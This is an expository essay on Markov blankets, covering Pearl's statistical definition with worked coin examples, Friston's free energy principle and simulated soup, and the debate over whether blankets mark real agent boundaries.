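# Markov Blankets and the Boundary Between an Agent and Its Environment

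## Conditional independence and the Markov blanket

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets of variables. Once the blanket's values are known, the values on one side give no further information about those on the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the concept in the 1980s while working on networks of uncertain propositions. Its first use was to reduce computation, because a program estimating one variable among thousands can ignore most of the others once it has the values of that variable's blanket. Writers in theoretical neuroscience, philosophy of mind and AI safety have since used the concept more ambitiously, to define the boundary between an organism or agent and its environment.

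A Markov blanket is a statistical relation, and the question is whether it can mark the edge of an agent, meaning a thing that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The inside of a cell and the medium around it affect each other only through the membrane, which *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) offers as an intuitive example of a blanket. If the idea works in general, a researcher could find the edges of agents in data without first deciding what the agents are. But *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues) argues that much of the literature conflates the blanket, which is in the first place a feature of a probability model, with the edge, which is a feature of the world. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), an application to product design, keeps the two separate. It treats the blanket as a formal property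 of a graph, with no physical meaning attached, and the physical boundary as an interpretation due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who also divides the blanket into a sensory and an active part. Whether that interpretation is sound depends a good deal on what the formal property is.

### Three coins

A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. A simple example has three random variables, each represented by a coin: an external coin E, a blanket coin B and an internal coin I. E is fair. B copies E with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the opposite face. I copies B in the same way, and whether it makes an error doesn't depend on E or on whether B made one.

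The variable I matches E if both copying steps succeed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or if both fail and the errors cancel, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total probability of a match is 0.82, so an observer who sees only that I shows heads should raise the probability of heads on E from 0.5 to 0.82.

The table gives the probability of each combination of E and I before and after the observer also sees B show heads.

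| Outcome | B unseen | B shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| E heads, I heads | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| E heads, I tails | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| E tails, I heads | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| E tails, I tails | 0.41 | 0.01 |

When B is unknown, E and I are correlated, since two unrelated fair coins would give 0.25 in every row. When B is known to show heads, every entry is the product of the separate probabilities for E and I. Each coin shows heads with probability 0.9, for example, so both show heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If I shows tails and B is unknown, the probability of heads on E falls to 0.18. If I shows tails but B is known to show heads, the probability of heads on E is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, the same as before the observer looked at I. The disagreement between I and B is evidence of a copying error between them, and that error has no bearing on E.

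This is conditional independence. In the definition that Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, use, E and I are conditionally independent given B if

P(E, I | B) = P(E | B) × P(I | B)

for all values of the three variables, leaving aside values of B that never occur. (The bar reads "given".) An equivalent condition is P(E | B, I) = P(E | B): adding I to B changes nothing about E. One may also swap E and I, so the definition treats the two sides alike.

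Conditional independence seldom holds exactly in real data, so researchers want a measure of how badly it fails. Information theory provides one, in bits. A variable's uncertainty, or entropy, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of its values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that shows heads with probability 0.82 has about 0.68 bits, and one that shows heads with probability 0.9 has about 0.47. The mutual information of two variables is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. For E and I that is 1 − 0.68, or about 0.32 bits. E and B share more, about 0.53 bits, because I gets all its information about E through B, and the second copying can only lose some of it.

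Conditional mutual information is the same drop for an observer who already has a third variable:

MI(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ { P(x, y | z) / ( P(x | z) P(y | z) ) }

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. When X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the whole sum vanishes. The converse holds too, as Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, note, so a value of zero is another way of stating the blanket condition. For the coins, an observer who knows B has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left about E, and still has 0.47 after seeing I. E and I share 0.32 bits, and given B they share none. B is a blanket between them.

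The same idea applies to continuous quantities. Da Costa and colleagues give an example with three that follow a joint normal distribution. For such distributions, the blanket condition holds exactly when the entry for the external and internal quantities in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. Their inverse matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2), with the blanket quantity in the middle. Inverting it shows that the external and internal quantities have a correlation of one third, which disappears when the blanket quantity is held fixed.

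### Reading a blanket off a graph

With three variables, one can check the condition by hand. For larger systems, Pearl draws the dependencies as a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a variable, each arrow is a direct dependence, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The coins make the graph E → B → I. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl attaches conditional probabilities to the arrows, so that the graph and its numbers together fix the probability of every outcome. For the coins, this is P(E) × P(B | E) × P(I | B). The important feature of the graph is that no arrow runs directly from E to I.

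Living things act on their surroundings and are acted on by them, which seems hard to represent in a graph that can't contain loops. Bruineberg and colleagues mention the usual remedy, which is to give every variable a separate node at each moment, so that influence only runs forward in time.

A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its children are the nodes its arrows lead to. Pearl's rule is that a node's parents, its children and its children's other parents (the co-parents, or "spouses" in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026)) form a Markov blanket around it. Bruineberg and colleagues draw a network of twenty variables in which one node has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Given those six variables, the node is conditionally independent of the other thirteen.

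Parents and children are an obvious choice. Co-parents are not, because a node and its co-parent may have nothing to do with each other. An example from Geiger and Pearl shows why the rule needs them. Rain can make the pavement wet, and so can a broken pipe, and on a wet pavement John may slip:

rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe

wet pavement → John slips

Suppose that rain and a broken pipe each have probability 0.1, independently of each other, and that the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of them occurs. Rain has no parents here, and its only child is the wet pavement. Once an observer sees the pavement, John's fall provides no further evidence about rain, but the state of the pipe does. The pavement is wet with probability 0.19, so seeing it wet raises the probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the observer then learns that the pipe has burst, the probability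 of rain drops back to 0.1, since the pipe accounts for the water. If the pipe is intact, rain is certain. Rain and the pipe shared no information at the start, but they share about 0.14 bits given the state of the pavement. The blanket around rain therefore has to contain the pipe.

Statisticians call a common effect of this kind a collider, because two arrows meet at it. Fixing the middle variable in a chain such as E → B → I, or in a fork where one cause has two effects, breaks the connection between the outer two. Fixing a collider, or anything downstream of it, instead creates a connection between its causes. A test called d-separation applies these rules to every path between two sets of nodes, and Geiger and Pearl prove that it is complete, meaning that it finds every conditional independence that follows from the arrows alone.

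Colliders can cause problems when looking for a Markov blanket at a physical surface. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a chemical reaction whose spots grow, divide, compete and die, rather like simple organisms. For each spot, Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical in the core and in a ring just outside, then tested whether the net flow of chemicals across the spot's boundary screens one from the other. Conditioning on the flow raised the information that core and ring share by 73 per cent, from about 0.11 to 0.19 bits, even though the flow is how a spot exchanges material with its surroundings and so seems the natural candidate for a blanket. Pearson attributes the increase to the flow being a collider, because diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on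 its two sides. Conditioning instead on the concentrations at the boundary lowered the shared information, but only by 19 per cent. These results show that not every quantity measured at a boundary will serve as a blanket, but core and ring averages are coarse summaries, so the results do not rule out a blanket in the full state of the system.

### Blankets and minimal blankets

Liu and Liu define a Markov blanket of some target variables as any set of variables given which the targets are independent of all the remaining variables. The set of all other variables qualifies, because no variables remain for the targets to depend on. A blanket is minimal if removing any variables from it would break this independence. A minimal blanket is called a "Markov boundary", a term that could be confusing in a debate about physical boundaries. However, *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal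 Structure Learning* (2026) and Bruineberg and colleagues reserve "Markov blanket" for the minimal set.

Pearl's rule always yields a blanket, but not always a minimal one. If the coins are changed so that I copies B with probability 0.5, the arrow from B to I may stay in the drawing, but I is now a fair coin independent of the other coins and needs no blanket. The faithfulness assumption excludes such cases by requiring that the distribution contain no independences beyond those the arrows imply. Under that assumption, the parents, children and co-parents form the only minimal blanket.

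Without it, there can be several minimal blankets. Suppose we add to the original three coins a fourth, B′, that always shows the same face as B. B and B′ each screen I from E on their own, so each is a minimal blanket. Liu and Liu show that a minimal blanket can fail to be unique only when variables can substitute for each other in this way. In theory, if B′ differs from B once in a million tosses, B is again the only minimal blanket. But no ordinary data set would reveal the difference, and an investigator studying a body with many redundant signals could easily face this problem.

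### Blankets that are not nodes

Every blanket so far has been structural, meaning that it consists of nodes in a given graph and can be read off the arrows. The general notion also admits any other random variable that does the screening, even if the graph has no node for it. If we replace B with ten coins, each of which copies E independently, and I responds only to the number of heads, then the structural blanket between E and I is all ten coins, because leaving one out leaves a path open. The number of heads is a function of the ten coins and screens E from I just as well, but it has no node in the graph.

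Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call the general notion a mediator. Their standard example is a die of unknown bias, whose rolls are informative about one another but become independent for someone who knows the bias. They also point out that either of any two variables is by itself a mediator between them. In the coin example, E screens E from I, since an observer who knows E has nothing left to learn about it. A structural blanket comes with a graph, whose arrows constrain what can influence what. Without the graph, the constraint has to come from somewhere else, and Wentworth and Lorell get it from a second condition, redundancy, which requires that the mediator be recoverable from either of the two variables alone. Any two mediators that meet this condition carry the same information, which removes the ambiguity. The condition is demanding, and the blanket coin B does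 not meet it, because B can be correctly inferred from E alone only nine times in ten, and likewise from I alone.

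## How a statistical shield became a boundary around an agent

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) derives blankets from physics instead of starting with a ready-made graph. Distant parts of a system usually affect each other only through whatever lies between them, and he argues that this is enough to give almost any such system a blanket. If the system also keeps its form over time, whatever the blanket encloses will appear to infer what is going on outside and to act on it. The claim about inference is the free energy principle, and it is the main reason neuroscientists and philosophers began to treat blankets as the edges of living things.

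### The free energy principle

"Free energy" here is a quantity from statistics, which took the name from physics by analogy. Suppose a statistician observes y and wants the probabilities of a hidden variable x. The exact answer, p(x | y), is often too expensive to compute, so the statistician takes a simpler distribution q(x) and adjusts it to come as close as possible. The free energy of q is

F = −log p(y) + D[ q(x) ‖ p(x | y) ]

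The quantity −log p(y) is the surprise, which is large when the observation is improbable. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the exact answer. It is never negative and is zero only when q is exact. Lowering F by changing q therefore brings q closer to the exact answer. The statistician can do this without knowing the exact answer, because an equivalent formula for F needs only q and the joint probabilities of x and y.

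In the earlier coin example, suppose E is hidden and the blanket coin B shows heads. B is fair, so the surprise is 1 bit. Given that result, the exact probability that E is heads is 0.9. A statistician who estimates 0.9 has a free energy of 1 bit, and one who estimates 0.5 has about 1.74 bits. A better estimate can remove the extra 0.74 bits but not the 1 bit of surprise, which depends only on the observation.

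A statistician with a fixed data set has to accept that remainder, but an animal can act to get a different observation. If its skin is warm nine-tenths of the time, warmth has a surprise of 0.15 bits and cold has a surprise of 3.32 bits, so a cold animal lowers its free energy by moving into the sun. The animal can thus improve its estimate through perception and change its observations through action, a combination that Friston and others call active inference.

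Friston goes beyond statistics by having a system's internal states, rather than a statistician, determine q. These states serve as q's parameters, much as the height of a mercury column can stand for a temperature. Friston divides all the states of a system into external, sensory, active and internal ones. The blanket consists of the sensory states, which external states influence, and the active states, which they don't. For a cell, Friston suggests the surface of the membrane as the sensory part and the protein filaments supporting it from beneath as the active part.

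The table gives the direct influences that the scheme allows.

| Influence of | on external | on sensory | on active | on internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External states | – | yes | no | no |
| Sensory states | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Active states | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Internal states | no | no | yes | – |

Internal and external states never affect each other directly. Internal states also don't cause sensory states, and external states don't cause active states. These last two absences give the blanket its direction, and *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) defines the blanket by them. Taken literally, this is a strict requirement. If a closed door can stop a hand, the hand's position is not an active state, because something external can influence it.

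To get from this partition to inference, Friston must also assume that the system is ergodic, which means that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. One can then treat that share as the probability of finding the system in that state. The system is in a steady state, meaning that these probabilities stay fixed while it moves from state to state. Random disturbances keep scattering the system, so its average motion must carry it back towards the states it occupies most often. Friston compares this to walking up a winding mountain path, where height is the logarithm of the probability and the winding is motion that circulates without gaining height.

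The probabilities that form this mountain cover the whole system, including its external states. But external states don't directly affect internal and active states, whose motion can therefore depend only on what external states are like on average, given the blanket. Internal and active states thus move as if they had an estimate of the external states. Friston concludes that one can always write down a free energy that this motion reduces, with the internal states encoding the estimate.

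Friston writes "appear to" throughout, which reflects a change in the argument. Earlier versions held that a system must minimise free energy or fall apart. Friston calls that reasoning somewhat tautological and reverses it, arguing that any system that holds together and has a blanket will look as if it were minimising free energy. Such a system needs no separate mechanism for inference. Critics have since disputed whether missing influences produce the conditional independence the argument needs, although *On Bayesian mechanics* maintains that essentially all physical systems have blankets.

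### The simulated soup

To show that blankets arise without anyone designing them, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which can be pictured as large molecules moving on a plane. Each has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical variables that follow the Lorenz equations, a source of chaotic behaviour. These variables respond to the average state of all subsystems within a distance of one unit. Neighbours also repel each other strongly, and attract each other more weakly if their electrochemical states are alike. Friction slows the subsystems down, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together. Friston picked a third of the subsystems at random and "closed" them, so they could not influence the electrochemical states of others.

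The simulation covered 2,048 simulated seconds in steps of 1/512 of a second. With most settings, the soup settled after about 1,000 seconds into a cluster of jostling neighbours. Friston then found the blanket.

1. Record who affects whom in a matrix A with a row and a column for every subsystem. An entry is non-zero if one subsystem was coupled to the other at any time in the last 256 seconds.
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The three terms pick out children, parents and co-parents. For rain in the earlier example, A finds the wet pavement and AᵀA finds the broken pipe.
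3. Score each subsystem by how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster, using the principal eigenvector of B, and label the eight highest scorers internal.
4. Take as the blanket all other subsystems that B links to those eight.
5. Label a blanket subsystem sensory if an external subsystem influences it, and active if none does.

This left 82 external subsystems, and so 38 in the blanket. In Friston's picture, the eight internal subsystems are close together and surrounded by the blanket, whose active subsystems support its sensory ones. Friston compares this arrangement to a cell with a cytoskeleton and receptors.

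The method makes a picture like this hard to avoid. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a spatial ring is no surprise when the forces are short-range and the particles are dense. The matrix mostly records which subsystems are near each other, so the blanket of a tight group is whatever surrounds the group. Any eight adjacent subsystems in the dense part of the soup would probably have acquired a ring too. Friston also chose the number eight rather than finding it in the simulation.

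Bruineberg and colleagues also object that the matrix counts only electrochemical influences, although the subsystems push and pull each other mechanically, and that Friston gives no reason for leaving the mechanical forces out. Friston's paper does partly answer this by saying that the two kinds of dependence share one matrix because both depend on position. This seems fair for most pairs, but it doesn't work for the third of the subsystems that are closed, and the active part of the blanket depends on them. Nearness is mutual, so two neighbours influence each other electrochemically unless one of them is closed. An active subsystem can therefore influence an external one without being influenced in return only if the external one is closed. But closing a subsystem, as Friston describes it, leaves its mechanical forces intact, so it still pushes on the active one, and the matrix omits that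 push. If the matrix included it, every blanket subsystem in contact with the outside would count as sensory, and no active subsystem would act on the outside directly.

Friston next checked whether the inside carries information about the outside. He summarised the electrochemical activity of the internal subsystems over the last 512 seconds in 32 patterns and used them to predict the movements of each external subsystem. As a control, he ran the external movements backwards in time, which keeps their rhythm but destroys any real connection with the inside. Five of the 82 external subsystems were more predictable than the most predictable control, and Friston puts the probability of this by chance at 0.00052. The most predictable subsystem was the farthest from the internal group.

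So the simulation contains a statistical connection across the blanket, at least for a few subsystems at the periphery. This is weaker evidence of inference, because the internal and external coins are correlated too, and nobody would say the internal coin perceives anything. The predictor also used internal activity from before each movement and up to 16 seconds after it, so it was not purely a forecast. Friston acknowledges that influence runs in both directions, so the internal states may be causing the external movements they predict.

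In the last experiment, Friston prevented the soup's active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. Over the next 512 seconds the undamaged soup kept its arrangement, while all three damaged versions broke up. Friston takes this as evidence that the system maintains its own structure. A plainer explanation is that neighbours attract each other only if their electrochemical states are alike, and cutting the coupling removes the process that would keep those states alike. Friston reports no comparable damage to a group of external subsystems, which would have helped to show whether the internal group and its blanket are special. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* interprets the whole simulation in this deflationary way, arguing that what Friston calls inference is a natural consequence of ordinary physical interactions, and that the blanket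 is a sign that the animal is directly coupled to its environment rather than shut off from the world.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues treat the soup as the typical case of a concept changing its meaning. Friston built a graph to represent the soup, found a blanket in the graph, and then coloured in the particles as if the soup itself possessed the blanket. To keep the two ideas apart, they call a blanket that is a property of a model a Pearl blanket, and a blanket that is a real boundary in the world a Friston blanket. Their argument goes roughly like this:

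1. A Pearl blanket is a property of a probability model.
2. Which blankets a model contains depends partly on the modeller's choices.
3. Writers on the free energy principle treat blankets as real boundaries, and draw conclusions from them about where organisms and minds end.
4. The definition of a Pearl blanket does not imply that any such boundary exists.
5. So these conclusions depend on additional premises, and the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not support those premises.

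Few people would dispute that the location of a Markov blanket depends on modelling choices. Bruineberg and colleagues support this claim by observing that researchers usually prefer the simplest model that accounts for their data. Brain scans, for instance, measure activity in small blocks of tissue, so a model fitted to scans cannot represent the firing of single neurons. A different instrument would justify a different graph, and the blankets might then fall in different places even though the brain had not changed.

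Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 article by Allen and Friston in which the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket". A page later, Allen and Friston treat the blanket as the boundary itself, which the system has to conserve in order to exist. Bruineberg and colleagues also quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who says that the agent disappears if its blanket breaks down. *Multiscale integration* identifies the blanket of a cell with its plasmalemma, the outer membrane. This can't be literally true, because a membrane is made of molecules and can burst, while a Markov blanket is a set of variables. The question is what looser relation the writers have in mind.

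Treating a Markov blanket as an agent's boundary requires extra premises. One is that the arrows in the graph match real causal influences at the right level of detail. Another is that the internal set belongs to an agent and isn't just a region the modeller picked. Half a cell can have a blanket too, and Bruineberg and colleagues use a diagram of the knee-jerk reflex to argue that the formalism doesn't determine which nodes belong to the agent. They object that writers rarely state such premises while presenting the conclusions as if they came from the mathematics, though they don't claim that the premises are false.

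Bruineberg and colleagues link the two kinds of blanket to two research projects. In "inference with a model", somebody outside a system uses a model to estimate what is happening inside it. A neuroscientist does this with brain scans, and perhaps an animal does it with its senses. Any blankets are then tools for whoever uses the model. In "inference within a model", some nodes of the model are themselves the agent, and they infer the states of other nodes. The soup belongs to this second project, and Bruineberg and colleagues accept it as an idealised demonstration, much as biologists study lifelike patterns in the Game of Life, a simple computer-generated world of cells on a grid. Using the soup to learn where real organisms end would require assuming that the mathematical structure is more than a description of them.

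Defenders of the free energy principle must therefore either keep the modest blankets and give up the conclusions about real boundaries, or keep those conclusions and argue for the premises that support them.

### Realists and instrumentalists

The journal also published 35 commentaries on the paper, in which defenders of the free energy principle did not all answer the criticism in the same way. Some of the disagreement is about scientific models in general. Realists hold that a successful model describes the structure of the world, including the parts we can't observe, while instrumentalists hold that a model has to be useful but need not be true.

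Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, defends an instrumentalist reading. On this view, the free energy principle is physics, and physical models are useful fictions. A scientist who models an organism as inferring the causes of its sensations is still only modelling it, so the difference between inference with a model and inference within a model loses most of its importance. Ramstead adds that scientists can test models of an organism's boundary by comparing how well they account for data.

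This position is coherent, but it accepts much of what Bruineberg and colleagues say, since they don't object to blankets as modelling tools. It is also hard to reconcile with some earlier statements. Bruineberg and colleagues note that in 2019 Ramstead and co-authors described their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as "ontological", meaning that they are about what exists, and wrote of letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". Ramstead replies that this "formal ontology" was only ever an attempt to construct scientific models of boundaries. If so, the best-supported boundary is the one in the model that best fits the available data, and it may move with new data.

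Ramstead also denies that there are two kinds of blanket. Pearl's arise in static networks and Friston's in systems that change over time, but both meet the same definition. Ramstead compares them to the number 1, which is the same object among the natural numbers and among the real numbers, although its properties differ. For example, infinitely many real numbers lie between 1 and 2, but no natural numbers do. The comparison is good, but it may support Bruineberg and colleagues more than Ramstead. A mathematician can't extend a result about the natural numbers to the reals without a new proof, and Bruineberg and colleagues are asking for the equivalent of a new proof when researchers apply blankets from statistics to organisms.

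Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, take the realist side of the dilemma. They think that a mathematical theory represents the world by sharing its structure, so there is no fallacy in attributing a model's structure to the thing modelled. Bruineberg and colleagues compared blankets to the contour lines on a map. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that a walker who sees contour lines rightly expects a slope. Looking for brown lines on the hillside would be a mistake, but so would expecting a river to be the colour of ink. They also reject the argument from modelling choices. If scientists with different interests pick out different sets of dependencies, the world may contain many such sets, all of them real.

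This is the stronger reply, because it names the missing premise and defends it. The premise is a common one, since anyone who takes physics to describe real structure relies on something like it. But the reply does not settle particular cases. Kiefer and Hohwy say that realism about blankets in living systems depends on how well descriptions of this kind fit the evidence. They also give up the use of blankets that matters most for finding agents in data, because on their view something other than the blanket has to locate the boundary first. They write that people can tell organisms from their environments well enough without the free energy principle, and that the principle is of interest because it explains how systems maintain their boundaries, "however initially identified".

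In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) considers whether Pearl and Friston blankets are different things, whether blankets are used in an ontological sense, and whether any one blanket is privileged. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) give a longer defence in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They argue that the charge of confusing map and territory fails because the theory keeps two levels apart. The scientist has a model of a system, and in that model one part of the system behaves as if it had a model of another part. The theory is thus a map of the part of the territory that behaves like a map. They add that such a model is optimal in that it assumes as little as possible beyond the constraints the modeller has imposed.

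The point about levels is sound. Describing an animal as a maker of models is no more a fallacy than describing a person as a maker of maps. But this doesn't show that the blanket is a real edge, and neither does optimality, because the result depends on the constraints. Ramstead and colleagues offer a different argument for the edge, that a thing whose states could not be told apart from everything else would not exist. That may well be true, but it shows that the edge is a blanket only if telling a thing apart from its surroundings requires conditional independence, and not, say, a difference in chemical composition or a surface that resists pressure. Bruineberg and colleagues wanted this kind of additional premise to be stated.

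The commentaries did not change the minds of Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues. Their reply, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), is organised around whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits one to, and what they can explain. It ends by criticising the "indiscriminate use" of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

### The "Markov blanket trick"

A separate objection is that the free energy principle applies to too much. In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) deny both that it is the general principle its supporters take it to be and that active inference can model every biological and cognitive process. The trick is to extend Bayesian inference to any subject by first drawing a blanket around part of it. The part inside, whether a brain, a cell or a droplet of oil, then counts as inferring the part outside. The description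 fits because of how the modeller set things up.

Bruineberg and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showing that even a steam engine with a centrifugal governor performs active inference in the formal sense. The governor is a pair of spinning weights that reduce the steam supply when the engine runs too fast. Engineers already understood this device well without attributing beliefs or perception to it, so it is fair to ask what the new vocabulary adds.

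*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that Raja and colleagues' argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that later work on the free energy principle answers the problems they raise. The title refers to a common kind of philosophical disagreement, in which two people agree that a premise leads to a conclusion, but one accepts the conclusion while the other rejects the premise.

The principle's defenders and critics disagree less about its breadth than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ramstead and colleagues allow that, on one reading, anything coupled to something else holds a model of it in the "very trivial sense" that its states carry an estimate of the other thing's states. They regard this generality as a strength, as it would be in a law of physics. But if the principle applies to both the governor and the engineer, we can't use it alone to tell which of them is an agent.

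## Whether interacting systems really have such a boundary

Realists and instrumentalists mostly assume that interacting systems have Markov blankets. Whether they do depends on two claims that are easy to confuse. The mechanical claim is that internal and external states influence each other only through sensory and active states. The statistical claim is that an observer who knows the present sensory and active states would learn nothing more about the internal states from the external ones. The mechanical claim is often easy to defend, since a molecule has to cross the membrane to get into a cell. But Friston's argument that internal states appear to infer external ones depends on the statistical claim, which doesn't follow from the mechanical one.

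### Coins that remember

Suppose a cell took up sugar through its membrane a minute ago. The cell now has more sugar and the medium less, but the membrane may be in the same state as before. Inside and outside are then correlated in a way that the membrane's present state doesn't account for.

We can show this exactly by adding time to the coin example. Someone tosses the blanket coin B every second. One second after each toss, the external coin E and the internal coin I each take on the face that B showed, with probability 0.9 and independently of each other. E and I never influence each other, but at any moment both depend on B's previous toss, so they match with probability 0.82 and share 0.32 bits of information. B's present face is independent of its previous one, so knowing the present face does not reduce the information E and I share.

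With a separate node for each moment, the graph is

E now ← B one second ago → I now

and B's present face isn't on the path at all. The variable that screens E from I is a past state of the blanket. Most real boundaries change less abruptly than a tossed coin, so their present state preserves something of the past and knowing it removes part of the dependence. It removes all of it only if nothing that both sides remember has been lost from the boundary.

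### The counterexamples and the reply

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed that Friston's 2013 paper defines a blanket by missing influences, while later papers define it by conditional independence. They proved that neither definition implies the other.

Their counterexamples are systems of four fluctuating quantities. The table shows how strong each influence is in one of these systems, with each row listing what drives one quantity.

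| Rate of change of | External | Sensory | Active | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Sensory | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Active | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Internal | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

The entries of −1 pull each quantity back towards zero, while random noise keeps disturbing all four. The zeros are exactly where Friston's scheme forbids an influence, so the mechanical claim holds. The system settles into a joint normal distribution, which has a blanket only if the external–internal entry of its inverse covariance matrix is zero. That entry is −12/85, so the external and internal quantities still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active ones are held fixed.

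This correlation is modest, but it is not peculiar to this example. In the family of systems the example comes from, if one coupling is fixed, the correlation is zero only at a few isolated values of the other coupling.

In the opposite counterexample, every influence the scheme allows is −1/2, and the four it forbids are about −0.08. These four cancel the correlation that the others produce, so the system has an exact statistical blanket even though inside and outside act on each other directly. Finding a blanket in data therefore doesn't show that the two sides interact only through it.

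Biehl and colleagues also found that a system can meet both definitions without its internal states inferring anything. In one example, the four quantities form a chain, and the exact distribution of the external quantity, given the sensory quantity s, is a normal distribution centred on s/2. They then choose a "belief" centred on a fixed number μ, whatever the internal state is. The internal and active quantities still move as Friston's free energy formula requires, although this belief never responds to evidence and its divergence from the exact distribution, ½(μ − s/2)², has no upper limit.

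Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accept that missing influences do not in general produce a blanket. They answer that the free energy principle only applies to systems that have both, and they set out conditions that are sufficient for both:

- Coupling is sparse, so that every state lacks an influence from at least one other.
- Given all remaining states, active states are independent of external ones, and sensory states of internal ones.
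- No circulating motion links internal and active states with external and sensory ones.

The last condition refers to the winding part of Friston's mountain path, which physicists call solenoidal flow.

Friston and colleagues answer the counterexample, in which the belief never responds, by saying that the size of the divergence doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant. They also say that the belief belongs to the expected internal state given the blanket, not to the internal state at any particular moment, and admit that the 2013 paper left this out. This avoids the counterexample, but the expected internal state is a function of the blanket, so it can't contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. Biehl and colleagues ask why one should then attribute the belief to the inside at all.

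Friston and colleagues also concede that one can't apply the rule of parents, children and co-parents directly to the influences in a system like the simulated soup. Friston had used that rule to find the soup's blanket. The ring of subsystems around the internal group therefore shows which subsystems affect which, but it remains open whether the ring screens the group off statistically.

A mercury thermometer is an example of a system that has such a boundary. The ambient temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury is sensory, its volume is active and the height of the column is internal. Once we know the volume, knowing the ambient temperature doesn't help us predict the height. This is because a thermometer has no memory, so the height of its column depends on the volume now and not on how warm the room was yesterday. Most of the things that people want to call agents do have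 memory.

The reply is consistent, but it changes what the principle covers. Friston's 2013 paper seemed to argue that nearly every system with a boundary would have a Markov blanket. The revised principle covers only systems that have one, and researchers still have to find out how many do.

### How common blankets are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for them in the simplest systems that could have one. Like those of Biehl and colleagues, these are linear, meaning that each influence is proportional to its cause, and Aguilera and colleagues assumed that the influences between quantities are weak. They could then work out the external–internal entry of the inverse covariance matrix as a series in the strength of coupling. The first-order term is zero. For noise of unit strength and one quantity of each kind,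 the second-order term is

−¼ (C_es C_is + C_ea C_ia)

where C_es is the influence of the sensory state on the external state, C_is its influence on the internal state, and C_ea and C_ia are the corresponding influences of the active state.

Each product multiplies a blanket state's effect on the outside by its effect on the inside. Like the tossed coin B, a blanket state that affects both sides leaves a trace in each that remains after the state itself has changed. For a blanket to exist, the two products must be zero or happen to cancel. They are zero when influence runs in a loop from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external states, because then no blanket state affects both sides. With stronger coupling, higher-order terms generally make the inside and outside dependent again, even in this loop.

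How much this matters depends on the precision needed. If all four influences are 0.1, a tenth of the rate at which each quantity returns to its average, the remaining correlation is about 0.005, which few experiments could detect. Weakly coupled things therefore arguably have blankets for practical purposes. But they also have little to infer about each other, and the theory is supposed to apply to animals that depend heavily on their surroundings.

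The condition on circulating motion is more restrictive. To a first approximation, the circulation between two quantities is proportional to the difference between their influences on each other, so it disappears only if they push equally hard. In Friston's scheme, active states influence external states without any direct influence in return. The circulation between them can therefore be zero only if active states do not directly influence external states either, and the same reasoning removes the influence of sensory states on internal ones. What remains is a chain:

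external – sensory – active – internal

Biehl and colleagues had derived the same chain for the strictest version of the condition, and they doubted whether the labels still fit, since its active states can affect external states only through the sensory ones. Friston and colleagues think such chains may be ubiquitous where coupling is short-range, and compare one to a cell whose membrane lies over its cytoskeleton. Aguilera and colleagues object that the links would also have to be symmetric, whereas organisms exchange matter and energy with their environment asymmetrically.

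Another problem is that a system's motion can depend on its history. The free energy argument describes only the average motion for a given blanket state, across all the histories that could have led to that state. Aguilera and colleagues simulated linear systems and compared the most likely external state, given the blanket, with the path predicted by the average motion. The two diverged, even in a nearly noiseless case where the agent only observed its environment. In a system with two variables, the average motion pointed away from the resting point while the system was spiralling towards it.

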